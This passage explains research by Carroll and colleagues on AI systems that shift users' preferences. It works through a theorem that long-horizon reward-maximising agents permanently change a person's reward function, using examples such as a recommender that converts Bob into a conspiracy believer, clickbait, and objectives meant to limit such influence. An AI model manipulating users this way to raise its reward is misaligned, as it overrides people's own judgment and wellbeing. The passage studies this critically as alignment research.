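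Those higher numbers may not mean that she is better off. Subtracting 20 from every reward the changed self gives wouldn't alter how she ranks policies, since all policies run forever. But always influencing her would then have an average real-time reward of 0, and the agent would leave her alone. The subtraction matters here because the policy determines how often it applies. To use real-time reward, we have to compare how well off one self is with how well off another is, and we can't learn that from either self's preferences.

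We could restore a single fixed reward by making the person's cognitive state part of the MDP's state. Carroll and colleagues reply that we would still need a source for the reward of each combined state. If the source is the self present in that state, the result is the same as real-time reward. Otherwise, we still have to decide whose judgment to use. The r in the long-run average can therefore be a fixed function and still fail to describe what any version of the person wants.

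### Why a long horizon favours influence

In the paper's main example, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. His original self gives each exposure −100. The first one turns him into a believer, who gives each later one +100. If leaving him alone earns 0, then n exposures in a row earn a total of

$$-100+100(n-1)=100(n-2)$$

This is positive from the third exposure on. The original Bob would want the system never to show him this material, even if he became a believer, whereas the believer would want it to keep showing it to him, even if he stopped believing.

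The policy of always influencing Bob has a long-run average reward of 100, and it would still be 100 if the first exposure reduced his reward by a million. When a change is permanent, the original self is present for only finitely many steps, so his objections don't affect the average of real-time reward. Among the patient criteria, relative value would count them only to break a tie between policies with the same average.

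Carroll and colleagues use limiting averages to prove a more general result about agents with long but finite horizons. They consider a finite, deterministic environment where the person has two possible reward functions and an action can permanently switch her from one to the other. Suppose some policy earns a higher long-run average after the switch than any policy earns without it. Then, if the horizon is long enough, every policy that maximises total real-time reward will switch her.

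The proof uses a policy that goes to the state where the switch is possible, makes the switch, and then follows the better policy forever. The steps before the switch don't affect the long-run average, so this policy has the same high average as the better policy. Its lead in total reward over not switching therefore grows roughly in proportion to time and eventually exceeds any reward lost in making the switch.

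The proof compares only finitely many alternatives, so it leaves out policies whose choices depend on the date. The result still holds because, in a finite MDP, such a policy can collect only a bounded amount more total reward than it would by earning the best average at every step, however long it runs.

The theorem uses the long-run average to predict what a patient agent will do. It doesn't require the agent to maximise that average, or anyone to rank policies by it, but it does assume that the agent's objective is real-time reward. Carroll and colleagues argue that this is roughly true of recommender systems that learn to maximise clicks over time, since users click on what they want at that moment.

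The theorem doesn't apply if the averages are equal. In another of their examples, much like Jonsson's pair of streams, influencing the person earns the higher total over any odd number of steps, and leaving her alone earns more over any even number.

A short horizon isn't always a remedy. Clickbait raises a user's engagement immediately but makes her trust later recommendations less. An agent that looks only one step ahead will use it, while one with a longer horizon will avoid it if the loss of trust lowers later rewards.

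### Choosing which self counts

One alternative is to judge everything by the person's original reward function. This keeps r fixed, so the average ranking works as before, but it can lock in preferences that the person would have outgrown. For example, if Bob happened to be a believer when the system learned his reward function, the system would keep him a believer.

Maximising the long-run average of someone's original reward can also make them miserable. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would dislike the life. An agent that maximises his original reward encourages him to become a poet and keeps him at it. His later self assigns every step a reward of −10, but this policy is still the best by the long-run average of his original reward.

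Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, including ones that use the person's final judgment or the preferences she would have developed without the AI system. They find that each can encourage unwanted influence or make the system too cautious to be useful. The final judgment is especially easy to exploit, because an agent can ignore earlier objections as long as the person approves in the end. Prolonging a colonoscopy with a milder ending raises a similar worry even when the patient's tastes don't change, since it improves the memory by adding discomfort.

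Their most cautious proposal accepts a policy only if every possible self rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. Among the accepted policies, it picks one where no alternative would be better for one self without being worse for another. This avoids comparing one self's ratings with another's. In one example, someone can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and all her possible selves agree that staying stuck is worst, so an AI system may encourage either career. In Bob's case, the only acceptable policy is to leave him alone.

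That seems right for Bob, but the mathematics doesn't show whether a change is for the better. Carroll and colleagues give a similar example of an AI personal trainer. A tired client doesn't want nudges to exercise, but the nudges make him energetic, and he is then glad of them. Many people would welcome this kind of influence, but the cautious rule forbids it because the client objects when he is tired.
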